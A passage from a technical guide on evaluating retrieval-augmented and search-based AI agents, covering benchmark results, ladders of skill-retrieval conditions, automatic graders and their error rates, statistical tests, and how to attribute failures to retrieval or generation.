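With the same embedding search, session recall was 57% for Opus and 28% for GPT-5.2 without reasoning. Switching to keyword search or another embedding model changed each model's session recall by at most 5 points. Shi and colleagues also found no significant change in success when they re-ranked the results. In this store, what an agent found depended far more on how the model searched than on the search tool. They expect the tool to matter more in systems that allow only one or a few searches.

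Higher session recall did not always lead to more solved tasks. GPT-5.2 with high reasoning solved more tasks than Opus, even though it found fewer gold documents and ran more than twice as many searches. GPT-5.2 may still have found every gold document on more of the tasks, which can be seen from full coverage but not from average recall.

Another condition put the entire 195,000-token store into the prompt of each model that could hold it. Session recall was then 100% by definition, but no model solved more than 12% of the tasks. Access to every document therefore helps little if the agent has to pick out the relevant rules from hundreds of others. Session recall doesn't measure this difficulty, so the evaluator should also report how much irrelevant text was in the agent's context.

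The failures include both search errors and errors in using retrieved information. In one task, a customer asks which account has the highest referral bonus, and many agents searched only for credit cards, although other accounts also have bonuses. This is a search error by the model, because the right documents were available. In another task, a customer wants to dispute a transaction and raise a credit limit, but the bank rejects any increase while a dispute is open. Agents failed when they handled the requests in the order the customer gave them. If they had read the rule, this is an error in using it. An automatic grader attributed about 23% of failures to inefficient searching and unfounded assumptions, and about 5% to doing steps in the wrong order.

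Newer models have passed the March scores. Sierra's *τ-knowledge* (2026), a later report from the benchmark's developer, gives 37.4% for GPT-5.5, which could choose between keyword search, embedding search and a terminal. GPT-5.5 ran 9.1 searches per task, compared with 19.4 for GPT-5.2, and Sierra attributes the improvement to more precise queries. At the start of December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, a leaderboard for the same tasks, listed Qwen3.8 Max first with 51.3% and Grok 4.6 second with 50.7%. The leaderboard scores are not strictly comparable with those from March, because Artificial Analysis (2026) switched to a revised version of the benchmark in August.

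The best search scores are now well above the 39.7% that Opus 4.5 reached when given the gold documents. A gold-document score is a ceiling only for the model that produced it, and the later results don't include runs with gold documents, so they can't show how much of the progress came from better searching and how much from better use of the documents.

### A ladder of conditions for skills

Gold and search runs give two points, with several possible failures between them. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, added intermediate conditions, each of which makes the agent's work a little more realistic. They used 84 tasks from SkillsBench, which come with skills that people wrote for those tasks, and a store of 34,198 public skills. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.6, published in April 2026:

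| Condition | Tasks solved | Change | What the step adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored skills, with an instruction to load them all | 55.4% | – | – |
| Tailored skills, free choice | 51.2% | −4.2 | The agent decides what to load |
| Tailored skills among distractors | 43.5% | −7.7 | The agent must tell them from similar skills |
| Agent searches a store that includes the tailored skills | 40.1% | −3.4 | The agent must find them |
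| Agent searches a store without the tailored skills | 38.4% | −1.7 | The agent must adapt general skills |
| No skills | 35.4% | −3.0 | The agent loses the general skills too |

The first two steps concern loading, because the right skills were available throughout. Claude loaded all the tailored skills in 49% of runs when it could choose freely and in 31% when there were distractors, so the low loading rates seen on SRA-Bench appear here too. The third step adds retrieval, and the fourth changes the contents of the store. The last step measures how much general skills help when the agent has to find them itself.

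Each condition had 252 runs, so the drop of 1.7 points is about four runs and could easily be chance. The total drop of 20 points is much more reliable than the individual steps. The highest score is also better than most users could expect, because it came from skills tailored to the tasks. For a task about floods, these skills named the right data service, gave the address of the flood thresholds and included code for counting flooded days, which is close to a complete solution.

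The loss measured at each step depends on the order of the steps, because the failures overlap. Suppose that using the right skill is worth 20 points, that the agent loads it half the time when it is available, and that search finds it for 65% of tasks. An evaluator who adds free choice first sees the gain fall from 20 points to 10, then lose another 3.5 when search is added. An evaluator who adds search first sees a loss of 7 points from search and then 6.5 from free choice. Both end at 6.5 points, but the first evaluator would conclude that loading is the main problem, and the second that the two matter about equally. Similarly, the loss at the retrieval step in the table may be small because Claude was already leaving many of the right skills unopened. One remedy is to average each step's loss over the possible orders.

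The ladder also differs for other models. Kimi K2.5, in its own harness, loaded skills in 86% of the free-choice runs, and an instruction to load everything made almost no difference (38.5% compared with 38.9%), so a developer would gain little by encouraging it to open more skills. Because each model ran its own searches, differences between models at the retrieval step reflect both how they search and how they handle the results.

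Liu and colleagues also tested the search tool separately from the agent's use of it. A single embedding search with the task description as the query put 47.0% of the tailored skills in the top five. When Claude wrote and revised its own queries, the figure was 63.1% with the same kind of search, but only 26.6% with keyword search alone. The choice of tool mattered more here than in τ-Knowledge, so an evaluator cannot assume that a capable agent will make up for a weak tool.

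They also tried to recover the losses by letting the agent attempt the task, judge which skills had helped, and rewrite them before a fresh attempt. This raised Claude's score from 40.1% to 48.2% when the store included the tailored skills. Without those skills in the store, the score hardly changed (from 38.4% to 37.9%), so the extra attempt alone cannot explain the gain. Claude could recover much of what it lost at the lower steps if the useful content was somewhere in its search results.

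### Whether gold documents remove useful exploration

A gold run is meant to remove the retriever's mistakes, but it also removes the agent's search, which can make the task easier in ways that no retriever could. The selection of documents is a clue, since an agent that receives a policy on disputes together with one on credit limits has good reason to suspect that they interact. The agent also no longer has to decide when it has read enough.

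Giving an agent its documents at the start, instead of letting it search, can also make the task harder. An agent that searches a document store learns which terms the documents use, which alternatives exist and what it could not find. In a conversation, it may not need a particular document until late. Sierra describes strong models that searched again when a customer became frustrated and found the right procedure for passing the case to a person. An agent given all its documents at the start may read that procedure before it has any reason to pay attention to it.

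The results from τ-Knowledge suggest that giving an agent the gold documents usually helps more than the loss of exploration hurts. All six model settings in the main comparison scored higher with gold documents than with any search method, by an average of 13 points over terminal search. Exploration could still have been useful on some tasks. To find them, the evaluator can look for tasks that an agent repeatedly solves after searching but repeatedly fails with the gold documents.

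Two extra conditions can measure the effect more directly. In the first, the agent receives the gold documents and keeps its search tool. If it does better than with the gold documents alone, further searching helped, and the logs will record what it looked for. In the second, the agent has to search, but the tool adds any gold document that fits the query to the top of its results. This keeps the agent's exploration and removes most of the tool's errors. If the agent still does worse than in the ordinary gold run, the likely reasons are that it never searched for some of the documents or that the selection of documents in the gold run gave it clues.

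### Replaying a fixed search record

An evaluator can also separate searching from context use by recording one agent's session and giving another model the queries and everything they returned, in the original order. The second model cannot search and has to complete the task from this record. Because both models have the same material, a difference in success reflects how they use it.

Here is a constructed example with two models that both search and both answer, in percent of tasks solved:

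| | Model X answers | Model Y answers |
|---|---|---|
| From X's search record | 50 | 61 |
| From Y's search record | 37 | 48 |

X and Y score about the same when each answers from its own searches, at 50% and 48%. But scores are 13 points higher with X's searches than with Y's, whichever model answers, and Y scores 11 points higher than X when both use the same search record. A developer could therefore try letting X search and Y answer. This division into two skills would not hold if the benefit of a search record depended heavily on which model answered.

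The record should leave out the first model's reasoning and notes, which may already contain the answer. Even the queries can leak information, because a query that names a particular person shows that the first model already suspected that person. The evaluator can check for this by running a version with only the documents. Each model should also replay its own record. If X solves 50% of tasks live and only 42% from its own record, the replay format lowers X's score by 8 points and probably affects the other cells of the table too.

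A replay cannot test how a model would respond to poor results, because the next query is already in the record. A model that would have noticed the missing inventory page has no chance to search for it. The evaluator has to test that ability with live searches over a fixed corpus, so that the same query returns the same results for every model and on every run.

Tasks are harder to replay when the agent's actions affect what happens next. In τ-Knowledge, the customer's replies and the state of the database depend on what the agent does, so the recorded run no longer applies once the second model acts differently. The evaluator can replay the searches up to the first action and let the second model continue from there, or supply all the retrieved documents at the start of a new conversation. Supplying them all at the start is simpler, but it shows the model documents that the first agent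 found only later, in response to events that may not happen again.

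## Using automatic graders and knowing how far to trust the scores

Replays and matched conditions require many runs on every task. An evaluator with only one logged run per task can have an automatic grader score the retrieved material and the output separately. This costs much less, but the scores contain the grader's mistakes as well as sampling error.

### Scoring one answer claim by claim

Suppose an employee asks the IT department's assistant how to replace the certificate on a public web server. An expert's reference answer makes six claims:

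- Request the new certificate from the security team.
- Do this at least ten days before the old one expires.
- Install the new certificate on the test server first.
- Restart the web service.
- Record the new expiry date in the inventory.
- Revoke the old certificate.

The retriever returns five passages with 20 sentences in total. Three of the passages contain the first five claims, with one sentence per claim, but no passage mentions revoking the old certificate. The assistant answers: "Ask the security team for a new certificate at least ten days before the old one expires. The team works Monday to Friday." The working days come from one of the passages.

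The grader first splits the answer into three claims and the reference into six. It then checks each of the assistant's claims against the passages and the reference, and each reference claim against the passages and the answer. The scores are simple counts:

- The passages support all three of the assistant's claims, so faithfulness is 100%.
- The passages contain five of the six reference claims, so the retriever found 83% of what the answer needed.
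- The answer includes two of those five claims, so the model passed on 40% of the useful information it received.
- The answer includes two of the six reference claims, or 33%.

The answer is fully faithful, but an employee who followed it would not install the certificate. The scores multiply like the terms of the success identity, with claims in place of tasks: 5/6 × 2/5 = 2/6. If the model had added a correct claim from memory, it would add a term like b. For a workflow, the evaluator can count required components instead of claims.

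### RAGAS, TRACe and RAGChecker

Three frameworks made this kind of grading popular. Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, introduced RAGAS, which needs no reference answer. Friel, Belyi and Sanyal (2024), in *RAGBench*, proposed a set of measures called TRACe, which also works without one. Ru, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGChecker*, compare claims with a reference answer, as in the example. The frameworks use similar names for different quantities:

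| What the score measures | RAGAS | TRACe | RAGChecker | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output claims that the material supports | Faithfulness | Adherence (yes or no for the whole output) | Faithfulness | 3/3 |
| Sentences in the material that help answer the question | Context relevance | Relevance | – | 5/20 |
| Passages that contain a reference claim | – | – | Context precision | 3/5 |
| Sentences in the material that the output uses | – | Utilisation | – | 3/20 |
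| Useful retrieved information that the output includes | – | Completeness | Context utilisation | 2/5 |
| Reference claims that the material contains | – | – | Claim recall | 5/6 |
| Reference claims that the output includes | – | – | Recall | 2/6 |

The same answer scores 15% for "utilisation" in TRACe and 40% in RAGChecker. An ideal answer would score only 25% for utilisation in TRACe, because five of the 20 retrieved sentences are useful. TRACe's completeness is the closest match to RAGChecker's utilisation, although TRACe counts sentences and RAGChecker counts claims. Completeness is measured against the retrieved material, so an answer could score 100% even if the retriever had missed most of what the task needed.

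The RAGAS column describes the 2023 paper. Later versions added context recall and context precision, which *Tug-of-War within A Decade* (2026) defines. Context recall is the same idea as RAGChecker's claim recall. Context precision gives more credit when relevant passages rank higher, so it is not comparable with RAGChecker's context precision.

Grading against a reference answer can also penalise true claims. RAGChecker counts any claim that is not in the reference as incorrect, so it would mark down the sentence about working days even though it is true.

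None of these scores replaces running the model without retrieved passages. RAGChecker, for example, counts a claim as used context if it appears in both the passages and the answer, even if the model already knew it.

The gap between faithfulness and completeness also appeared in RAGChecker's original tests, which covered 4,162 questions in ten subject areas. With the better of two retrievers, Llama 3 70B scored 95.9% on faithfulness, but it used only 57.6% of the relevant claims it received and covered 50.4% of the reference claims. GPT-4 was less faithful (92.9%) but covered slightly more of the reference claims (53.0%). These models are old. GPT-4 had also written many of the reference answers by expanding short ones, so some of the missing claims may not have mattered to a user.

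Early checks of these graders were small. Es and colleagues used 50 Wikipedia pages and had the grader choose between two answers or two contexts. It agreed with people 95% of the time on faithfulness and 70% on context relevance, where guessing would give 50%. Friel and colleagues checked their relevance and utilisation labels on 40 examples. Agreement was 78% for relevance and 94% for utilisation. In both studies, the grader was weakest at judging the relevance of the retrieved material.

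### Recent tests against human labels

Since 2025, larger tests have found that automatic graders are better at ranking systems than at labelling single cases. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) compared how GPT-4o and trained assessors from NIST, the US standards institute, judged whether a cited passage fully, partly or not at all supported a sentence. They gave the same label to 56% of 6,742 sentence-passage pairs. GPT-4o was more lenient, labelling 1,211 pairs "no support" compared with the assessors' 2,338. But the two rankings of the 45 systems were similar, with a Kendall's tau above 0.79.

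The assessors made mistakes as well. They sometimes overlooked a statement in the middle of a passage or relied on what they already knew. Another person re-examined a sample of the disagreements and agreed with GPT-4o in 51% of cases and with the original assessor in 31%. Human labels therefore need checking before an evaluator treats them as the truth.

A grader can rank systems well and still give scores that are too high. In *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) report how many essential facts each system's answers fully stated. NIST assessors and GPT-4.1 both checked answers from 20 systems against the same human-edited list of facts. GPT-4.1 gave every system a higher score, raising the average from about 0.25 to 0.34. It also reversed the top two systems, which scored 0.39 and 0.37 with the assessors but 0.48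 and 0.50 with GPT-4.1. Automatic graders can also be too strict. *The Great Nugget Recall* (2025) reports that automatic matching in the previous year's track tended to downgrade some facts from full to partial support.

Agreement between two graders is poor evidence that either is right. In *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 label whether evidence supported each of 160 sentences. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the models scored 0.83 with each other but about 0.47 with people. They matched the human label about 90% of the time on short factual answers but about 60% of the time on expert questions.

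Graders that are cheaper to run varied even more. One small model, trained to judge whether one text implies another, scored 0.90 at separating supported from unsupported claims on short answers, but 0.53 on a set of long answers. Guessing gives 0.50. Ding and colleagues conclude that evaluators should test a grader on their own data, because success on one dataset does not reliably carry over to another.

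A high correlation with human scores can also mislead. *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (Brabant, 2026) compared scores from several grading libraries with two people's ratings of 96 answers from a telecommunications assistant. RAGChecker's claim recall, which is supposed to measure the retriever, correlated at nearly 0.7 with the ratings of the final answers, while ordinary recall, counted in words, correlated at 0.35. Brabant suspects that claim recall partly reflects how easy a question is. A score that measured only difficulty would also correlate with the ratings, because easy questions get better answers, but it would give every system the same result. Testing the grader on at least two systems that answer the same questions exposes this problem.

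### How grader error inflates retrieval failures

Researchers often accept a grader once it agrees with people about 90% of the time. *FAIR-RAG* (2025), for example, treats a grader of answer correctness as reliable because it matched an expert on 90% of 300 answers. That level of agreement may not be enough for counting retrieval failures.

Suppose the retriever supplied sufficient material in 800 of 1,000 cases, and a sufficiency labeller like the one Joren and colleagues built is right 90% of the time on each class:

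| | Grader says sufficient | Grader says insufficient | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly sufficient | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Truly insufficient | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| Total | 740 | 260 | 1,000 |

The grader flags 260 retrieval failures instead of 200. Of those 260, 80 (31%) had sufficient material, so a developer who inspects the flagged cases will often find nothing wrong with the search. The problem gets worse as the retriever improves. If 95% of cases had sufficient material, the grader would report a failure rate of 14% instead of 5%, and 68% of the cases it flagged would be false alarms.

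These errors also distort the other terms of the success identity. Suppose the model completes 75% of tasks with sufficient material and 20% of the rest, and the grader's mistakes are unrelated to whether the model succeeds. Using the grader's labels, we would calculate a as about 74%, which is close to the truth, but b as 37%. The model appears to succeed often without sufficient material, mainly because many of the cases the grader labeled insufficient were sufficient.

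An evaluator who knows the error rates can correct the total. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula from medical testing:

true share = (reported share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here sensitivity is the grader's accuracy on truly sufficient cases, and specificity is its accuracy on truly insufficient ones. In the example, the formula gives (0.74 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.80. It corrects the total but doesn't show which 100 cases the grader mislabelled.

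The correction is only as precise as the error-rate estimates. If they come from 100 randomly chosen hand labels, the 95% confidence interval around the corrected 80% extends about 8 points either way. Those 100 labels alone, without the grader, give an interval of the same width.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compares this formula with PPI++, a method that makes better use of the labels. PPI++ starts with the share of sufficient cases among those labeled by hand, then adjusts it according to how the grader's results on that sample differ from its results on all the cases. In this example, it would narrow the interval to about 6 points either way.

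Comparing two systems is riskier, because the grader may be more accurate on one system's outputs than on the other's. Fiedler tested this with two models answering biology questions. One grader's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.09 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 on Qwen2.5's, where 0 means a useless grader and 1 a perfect one. Applying one model's error rates to both produced a confident result in favour of the wrong model. Evaluators should therefore hand-label outputs from every system they compare.

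### Sampling error and repeated runs

Even with a perfect grader, a score is uncertain because it comes from a limited number of tasks. With 97 tasks, as in τ-Knowledge, and one run each, a success rate of 25% has a standard error of √(0.25 × 0.75 / 97), or 4.4 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 16% to 34%.

Part of this error comes from the agent's inconsistency between runs, and the rest comes from the choice of tasks. Repeating each task reduces only the first part. If the two contribute equally to the variance, running each task four times instead of once lowers the standard error from 4.4 to 3.5 points. If the agent always solves the same quarter of the tasks, repetition doesn't help, and the evaluator needs more tasks.

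A single run can still be misleading. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes one configuration that led another by 5.4 points in one run but by only 0.35 points after repeated runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) estimates that detecting a true improvement of 2 points takes about nine runs of the whole benchmark per agent, and detecting an improvement of 1 point takes 36. These estimates are for improvement on the same fixed tasks, and generalising to new tasks also requires allowing for how scores vary with the tasks chosen.

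### Paired comparisons

When two systems attempt the same tasks, the evaluator should compare them task by task. For example, if a new retriever turns 30 failures into successes and 18 successes into failures on a set of 200 tasks, the other 152 results are unchanged. The system then succeeds on 12 more tasks overall, which raises its success rate by 6 percentage points.

McNemar's test uses only the 48 tasks that changed. If the retrievers were equally good, about 24 should have changed each way. The test statistic is (30 − 18)² / (30 + 18) = 3.0, which gives a p-value of about 0.08, meaning that equally good retrievers would produce a split at least this uneven about 8% of the time.

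The exact version of the test treats the 48 changes as coin tosses and gives a p-value of about 0.11. The choice of version can determine whether a close result counts as significant. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports a comparison with p-values of 0.049 and 0.054, on either side of the usual 0.05 threshold. The evaluator should choose the test before seeing the results.

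A confidence interval is more informative than a p-value because it shows how large the improvement could be. A *paired bootstrap* produces one in three steps:

1. Draw 200 tasks at random from the 200, allowing repeats, and keep both systems' results for each task together.
2. Calculate the difference in success on that sample.
3. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

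In this example, the interval runs from about −1 to 13 points, so the new retriever could be slightly worse or much better. If there are several runs per task, each draw should include all the runs of the chosen task, because treating runs as separate tasks would make the interval too narrow.

### Why ratios are noisier than differences

The recovered share divides one uncertain gain by another. Suppose 200 tasks give success rates of 40% with no material, 50% with retrieved material and 60% with gold material. The recovered share is 0.10/0.20 = 0.5. If each gain has a standard error of 3.4 points, as in the paired example, the 95% interval for the share runs from about 0.2 to 0.8. (This allows for the fact that both gains use the same no-material score.)

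The share is less stable when gold material adds little. With rates of 40%, 44% and 48% and equally uncertain gains, it is still 0.5, but its uncertainty is two and a half times as large. The interval runs from about −0.2 to 1.2, so the retriever could be harmful or could beat the gold material. The interval is also only approximate, because the gain from gold material could be close to zero.

The evaluator should therefore report the two gains with their intervals beside any ratio. When bootstrapping the ratio, the evaluator must keep each task's results from all three conditions together in every draw. Like the ratio, the correction for grader error is unstable when its denominator is close to zero, which happens when the grader is poor.

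### Checking a grader by hand

An evaluator can check a grader in a few days of work:

1. Write down what each label means, with examples of borderline cases. For sufficiency, the definition should state whether the reader may combine facts from several passages.
2. Draw at least 100 cases at random from the agent's own logs, covering every system in the comparison. If one class is rare, add more cases that the grader put in that class, and weight the results to allow for the extra cases.
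3. Have two people label the cases independently, without seeing the grader's labels or the name of the system. Thakur and colleagues found that agreement with GPT-4o was 72% when assessors could see its label, compared with 56% when they couldn't. The two groups judged different topics, but some assessors were probably influenced by the label.
4. Measure how often the two people agree, then settle their disagreements. If they often disagree, the definition needs work before anyone can judge the grader.
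5. Adjust the grader's prompt on one part of the sample and measure its accuracy on the rest. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) used 540 labelled cases for adjusting the prompt and kept 108 for the final check.
6. Report accuracy separately for each class and each system. In the earlier example, a grader that called everything sufficient would agree with people 80% of the time and never find a retrieval failure.
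7. Repeat the check after changing the grader, its prompt or the kind of material in the store.

A hundred hand-labeled cases can be enough to rule out a bad grader, but they are too few to confirm that a grader is good. If a grader labels 45 of 50 truly sufficient cases correctly, its real accuracy on that class could be from about 79% to 96%. At 79%, the grader would report far more false retrieval failures than the table above shows, so a team that plans to act on small differences needs several hundred hand labels.

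## Dividing responsibility for errors between retrieval and generation

Calling a logged error a "retrieval failure" implies that the task would have succeeded with better material. Neither a person nor an automatic grader can confirm this from the log alone. The evaluator has to change the material and run the task again.

### Tracing one failure

Suppose the certificate agent builds a workflow that emails certificate owners without the communications team's approval. It had received the five-item list from the second section, which includes the disk template and the inventory page but not the policy on emailing staff. The evaluator can trace the failure in four steps:

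1. Run the task several more times with the original material, to learn how often it fails.
2. Replace the material with the gold items and run the task the same number of times, keeping everything else the same.
3. If the task still fails, test whether the model can do it in any form. For example, list the required changes in the prompt, split the task into smaller steps, or accept a plain-text description instead of JSON. An expert should also try the task with only the gold items. If the expert fails too, the gold items are incomplete or the test itself is wrong.
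4. Check whether the original material was already sufficient. The evaluator should inspect what reached the model, because a later step may have dropped a retrieved item. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) calls this a packing failure.

| With gold material | Original material | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Insufficient | Retrieval error |
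| Succeeds | Sufficient | Error of use, which a cleaner list would have prevented |
| Fails | Sufficient | Error of use, or a task beyond the model |
| Fails | Insufficient | Errors on both sides |

The example is a retrieval error because the original list lacked the policy and the agent succeeds with the gold items. Step 3 matters for the two rows where the agent fails with gold material. If the model succeeds once the prompt lists the required changes, it has the necessary skills but did not work out from the material what to change. If it fails with every form of the prompt, the developer needs a stronger model or a simpler task.

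When results vary between runs, the evaluator can attribute failures to retrieval only by degree. Suppose the agent fails in 70% of runs with the originally retrieved material and 10% with the gold items. Using the gold items then prevents about (0.70 − 0.10)/0.70, or 86%, of the failures, but the evaluator can't know whether the logged failure was one of them.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes a rule that needs no reruns. If the retrieved material lacks what the answer needed, the failure counts as a retrieval error. If the material was adequate but the answer contradicts it or goes beyond it, the failure counts as a model error. If the material was adequate and the answer is faithful to it, a person should check the reference answer and the grader.

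This rule sorts many failures quickly, but it misses some model errors. The answer about the web-server certificate in the previous section was fully faithful but left out most of the useful claims in the passages, so someone following the rule would look for a mistake in the test. The rule also attributes a failure to retrieval whenever evidence is missing, even if the model would have failed with complete evidence.

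### Partial evidence

In one case from *MemFail* (2026), a set of stress tests for agent memory, the system retrieved only part of the necessary information. A user had said that Amara writes to her childhood teacher only when she is in her hometown. The system retrieved a vaguer memory, that she writes during "certain visits to places". When asked whether she would write from a distant resort, the model answered "Maybe".

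*MemFail* classifies this as a retrieval failure because the store contained enough information to recover the hometown condition. That seems right, since "maybe" is a reasonable answer from the retrieved memories. If the model had answered "yes", which those memories did not support, the evaluator should also have recorded an error of use. Evaluators therefore need to check an output based on partial evidence against both the correct answer and what a careful reader could conclude from that evidence.

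The evaluator can also add just the missing item instead of replacing the whole list. If adding the email policy to the original five items fixes the workflow, the missing policy caused the failure. If the agent succeeds only with the clean gold set, the distractors contributed too.

### Distractors and failures with two causes

Du (2026), in *What Would Fix This RAG Failure?*, tested both changes on the same failures. The study used 1,190 questions from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA that the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had answered wrongly. Du added the missing gold passages, removed retrieved passages that a checker had found unhelpful, or did both:

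| What fixed the answer | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Adding the missing evidence | 12.8% |
| Removing distractors | 10.8% |
| Only the two changes together | 7.5% |
| Either change alone | 2.1% |
| An inconsistent pattern, such as one change undoing the other | 2.3% |
| Nothing tested | 64.6% |

In 590 of the failures, the model already had all the gold passages. Removing distractors fixed 18.5% of these. In a separate sample, removing distractors worked 10 percentage points better than replacing them with unrelated text of the same length, so the shorter prompt does not explain the whole effect.

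When the retrieved evidence is sufficient but mixed with many distractors, either a better retriever or a more careful model could prevent the failure. Under the success identity, the failure counts against the model because the evidence was sufficient. This convention is reasonable, but the developer may still find it easier to shorten the list of retrieved passages than to improve the model.

Evidence was missing in the other 600 failures, so a grader that looked only at the material would have blamed retrieval for all of them. Du's totals imply that 288 of these (48%) stayed wrong after every change, so missing evidence was not the only problem in about half of the apparent retrieval failures. The proportion would probably be lower for a stronger model, and exact-match scoring may have rejected some good answers.

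Testing one change at a time can miss a failure with two causes. In one example, a model was asked where the creator of the television programme *Call for Help* works, and it answered "LockerGnome". Adding the missing evidence did not change this answer. Removing distractors instead changed it to "TechTV", which was also wrong. Making both changes produced the correct answer, "TWiT.tv".

The same can happen when one fault is in the material and the other is in the model. Suppose the certificate agent lacks the email policy and also leaves `server_owner` as the recipient. An evaluator who tries each repair separately will see the task fail both times, because the workflow won't run until the recipient is corrected and won't include the approval step without the policy. If a task still fails with gold material, the evaluator should therefore test the model-side repairs in step 3 with both the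 gold and the original material.

Du also tested whether software could predict the effective repair from the original question, passages and answer. The best predictor correctly identified how a failure would respond to all the repairs in 63.7% of cases, slightly below the 64.6% achieved by always predicting that no repair would help, though it had some success at predicting individual repairs. These results suggest that evaluators should rerun at least a sample of failures before relying on labels from logs.

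The pattern also depends on the model. Du repeated the experiment with four small models on the same questions. When two models both failed a question with missing evidence, they responded to the repairs in the same way in only 54–69% of cases, depending on the pair. The evaluator therefore has to repeat the diagnosis after changing the model.

### Lucky successes

An agent can also succeed after a retrieval error. *RAG-X* (2026), a framework for medical question answering, sorts answers by whether retrieval succeeded and how closely the model followed the retrieved text. It calls a correct answer after failed retrieval a "lucky guess."

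That label covers successes that are not due to luck, such as answers from parametric knowledge or from useful documents that annotators had not marked. Suppose the certificate agent adds an approval step although it never received the policy. The evaluator can rerun the task without any retrieved material. If the step appears just as often, the agent probably knew that companies commonly require such approval. If the step disappears, one of the retrieved workflows may have contained it, and removing them one at a time will show which. If the step rarely appears again under any condition, the first result was probably chance.

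An evaluator who labels only failed tasks will miss every retrieval error in tasks the model still completed correctly, and those errors may cause failures if the model or subject changes.

### Evidence that needs several searches

Sometimes the agent can't find the evidence because it doesn't yet know what to search for. Suppose an employee asks who must approve a new certificate for a server called `web-14`. One page lists the server under the payments service, a second names the service's owner, and a third lists who approves that owner's requests. A search for "web-14 certificate approval" finds the first page but misses the other two because the query doesn't mention the payments service or its owner.

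In *Bridge Starvation*, Qiu reproduced this failure with chains of two to five facts and up to 128,000 tokens of stored text. To repair it, Qiu kept the same retriever but had the model name one linking entity, such as the payments service, between searches. At 128,000 tokens, the repaired system answered 100% of questions correctly with two-fact chains, 90% with three-fact chains and 97% with four-fact chains. Each figure comes from only 30 questions, but the three- and four-fact scores are within 3 percentage points of the scores with gold evidence.

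The gold swap would correctly classify the original failure as a retrieval error. But a better search engine would be a poor remedy, because the failure occurred when the agent searched only once, and the existing engine could find the evidence when it received the right query.

With five-fact chains, the repaired system's retrieval coverage fell to 0.75 and the model began to fail at combining the facts, so both retrieval and generation contributed to the errors. The repair did not help on MuSiQue questions with short contexts, where missing links did not cause a single search to fail. An evaluator should confirm that missing links are causing the failures before adding more searches.

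Retrieval errors on such questions can have several causes. *BridgeRAG* (2026) describes a manual check of 50 cases in which a system failed to retrieve both gold passages:

- In 38%, it had the wrong linking entity.
- In 31%, neither passage was among the candidates.
- In 22%, the passages were available but a language model ranked the second one too low.
- In 9%, the system had retrieved an equivalent passage that annotators had not marked, so the retrieval error was in the labels.

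A document can also be useful only because it leads to the next search. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) attributes the value of such documents to an entity that the agent finds in them and uses in its next query. The page assigning `web-14` to the payments service does not include the certificate's approver, so it would look useless if tested alone. To measure its effect, the evaluator has to remove it and let the agent continue searching from that point.

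Finding the step where a long search went wrong is harder. Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026), in *When Failures Propagate*, introduced faults at known steps and let agents continue. They then tested whether several methods could find the faulty step in runs that ended in a wrong answer. In 51 such runs, they had changed a fact in the results of the second search:

| Method | Correct step found |
|---|---|
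| A language model reads the log | 49% |
| Repair one search, keep the others fixed, and ask for a new answer | 59% |
| Repair one search and let the agent continue from there | 14% |

The difference between 49% and 59% could be chance, and all three methods had access to the correct answer. The 14% probably results from testing the earliest step first. If the agent restarts from the first search, it also repeats the second search and may get clean results. The agent then answers correctly, and the method wrongly attributes the error to the first search. Keeping the later steps fixed is therefore better for finding the fault, while letting the agent continue shows whether a repair would help in practice.

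### A study that blames retrieval

In *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, Yuan, Su and Yao (2026) tried to determine which component causes most failures in agents that remember earlier conversations. They asked 1,540 questions about the ten conversations in the LoCoMo dataset, each about 600 turns long.

They stored each conversation in three ways: as raw chunks of three turns, as facts that a language model had extracted, and as one summary per session. They combined each store with three retrievers: keyword search, embedding search, and a hybrid that took candidates from both and had GPT-5.2 rank them. The retriever always returned five items, and GPT-5-mini wrote the answer. An automatic grader scored the answers, with these results in percent:

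| Storage | Keyword search | Embedding search | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw chunks | 59.2 | 77.9 | 81.1 |
| Extracted facts | 49.4 | 72.2 | 77.3 |
| Summaries | 62.7 | 70.1 | 73.3 |
| Average | 57.1 | 73.4 | 77.2 |

This is a *factorial design*, which tests every combination of the options. Testing each storage method with only one retriever would have been misleading, because summaries did best with keyword search and worst with the other two retrievers.

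The grader then sorted the wrong answers. It recorded a retrieval failure if the system had not supplied enough information, and a utilisation failure if the model had received at least one relevant memory but still answered wrongly. It put answers that contradicted the retrieved memories in a separate category. The grader also compared each answer with one that the model gave without any memories, and recorded the memories as "ignored" if the answer had not changed. These are the results for raw chunks, as percentages of all questions:

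| | Keyword search | Embedding search | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval failure | 35.3 | 15.8 | 11.4 |
| Utilisation failure | 5.1 | 5.4 | 6.2 |
| Contradicts the memories | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| "Ignored" | 24.8 | 9.2 | 6.6 |

Across all nine combinations, retrieval failures ranged from 11% to 46% and utilisation failures from 4% to 8%. Yuan and colleagues conclude that retrieval is the main bottleneck and that improving it would bring larger gains than making storage more elaborate.

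### How far that conclusion holds

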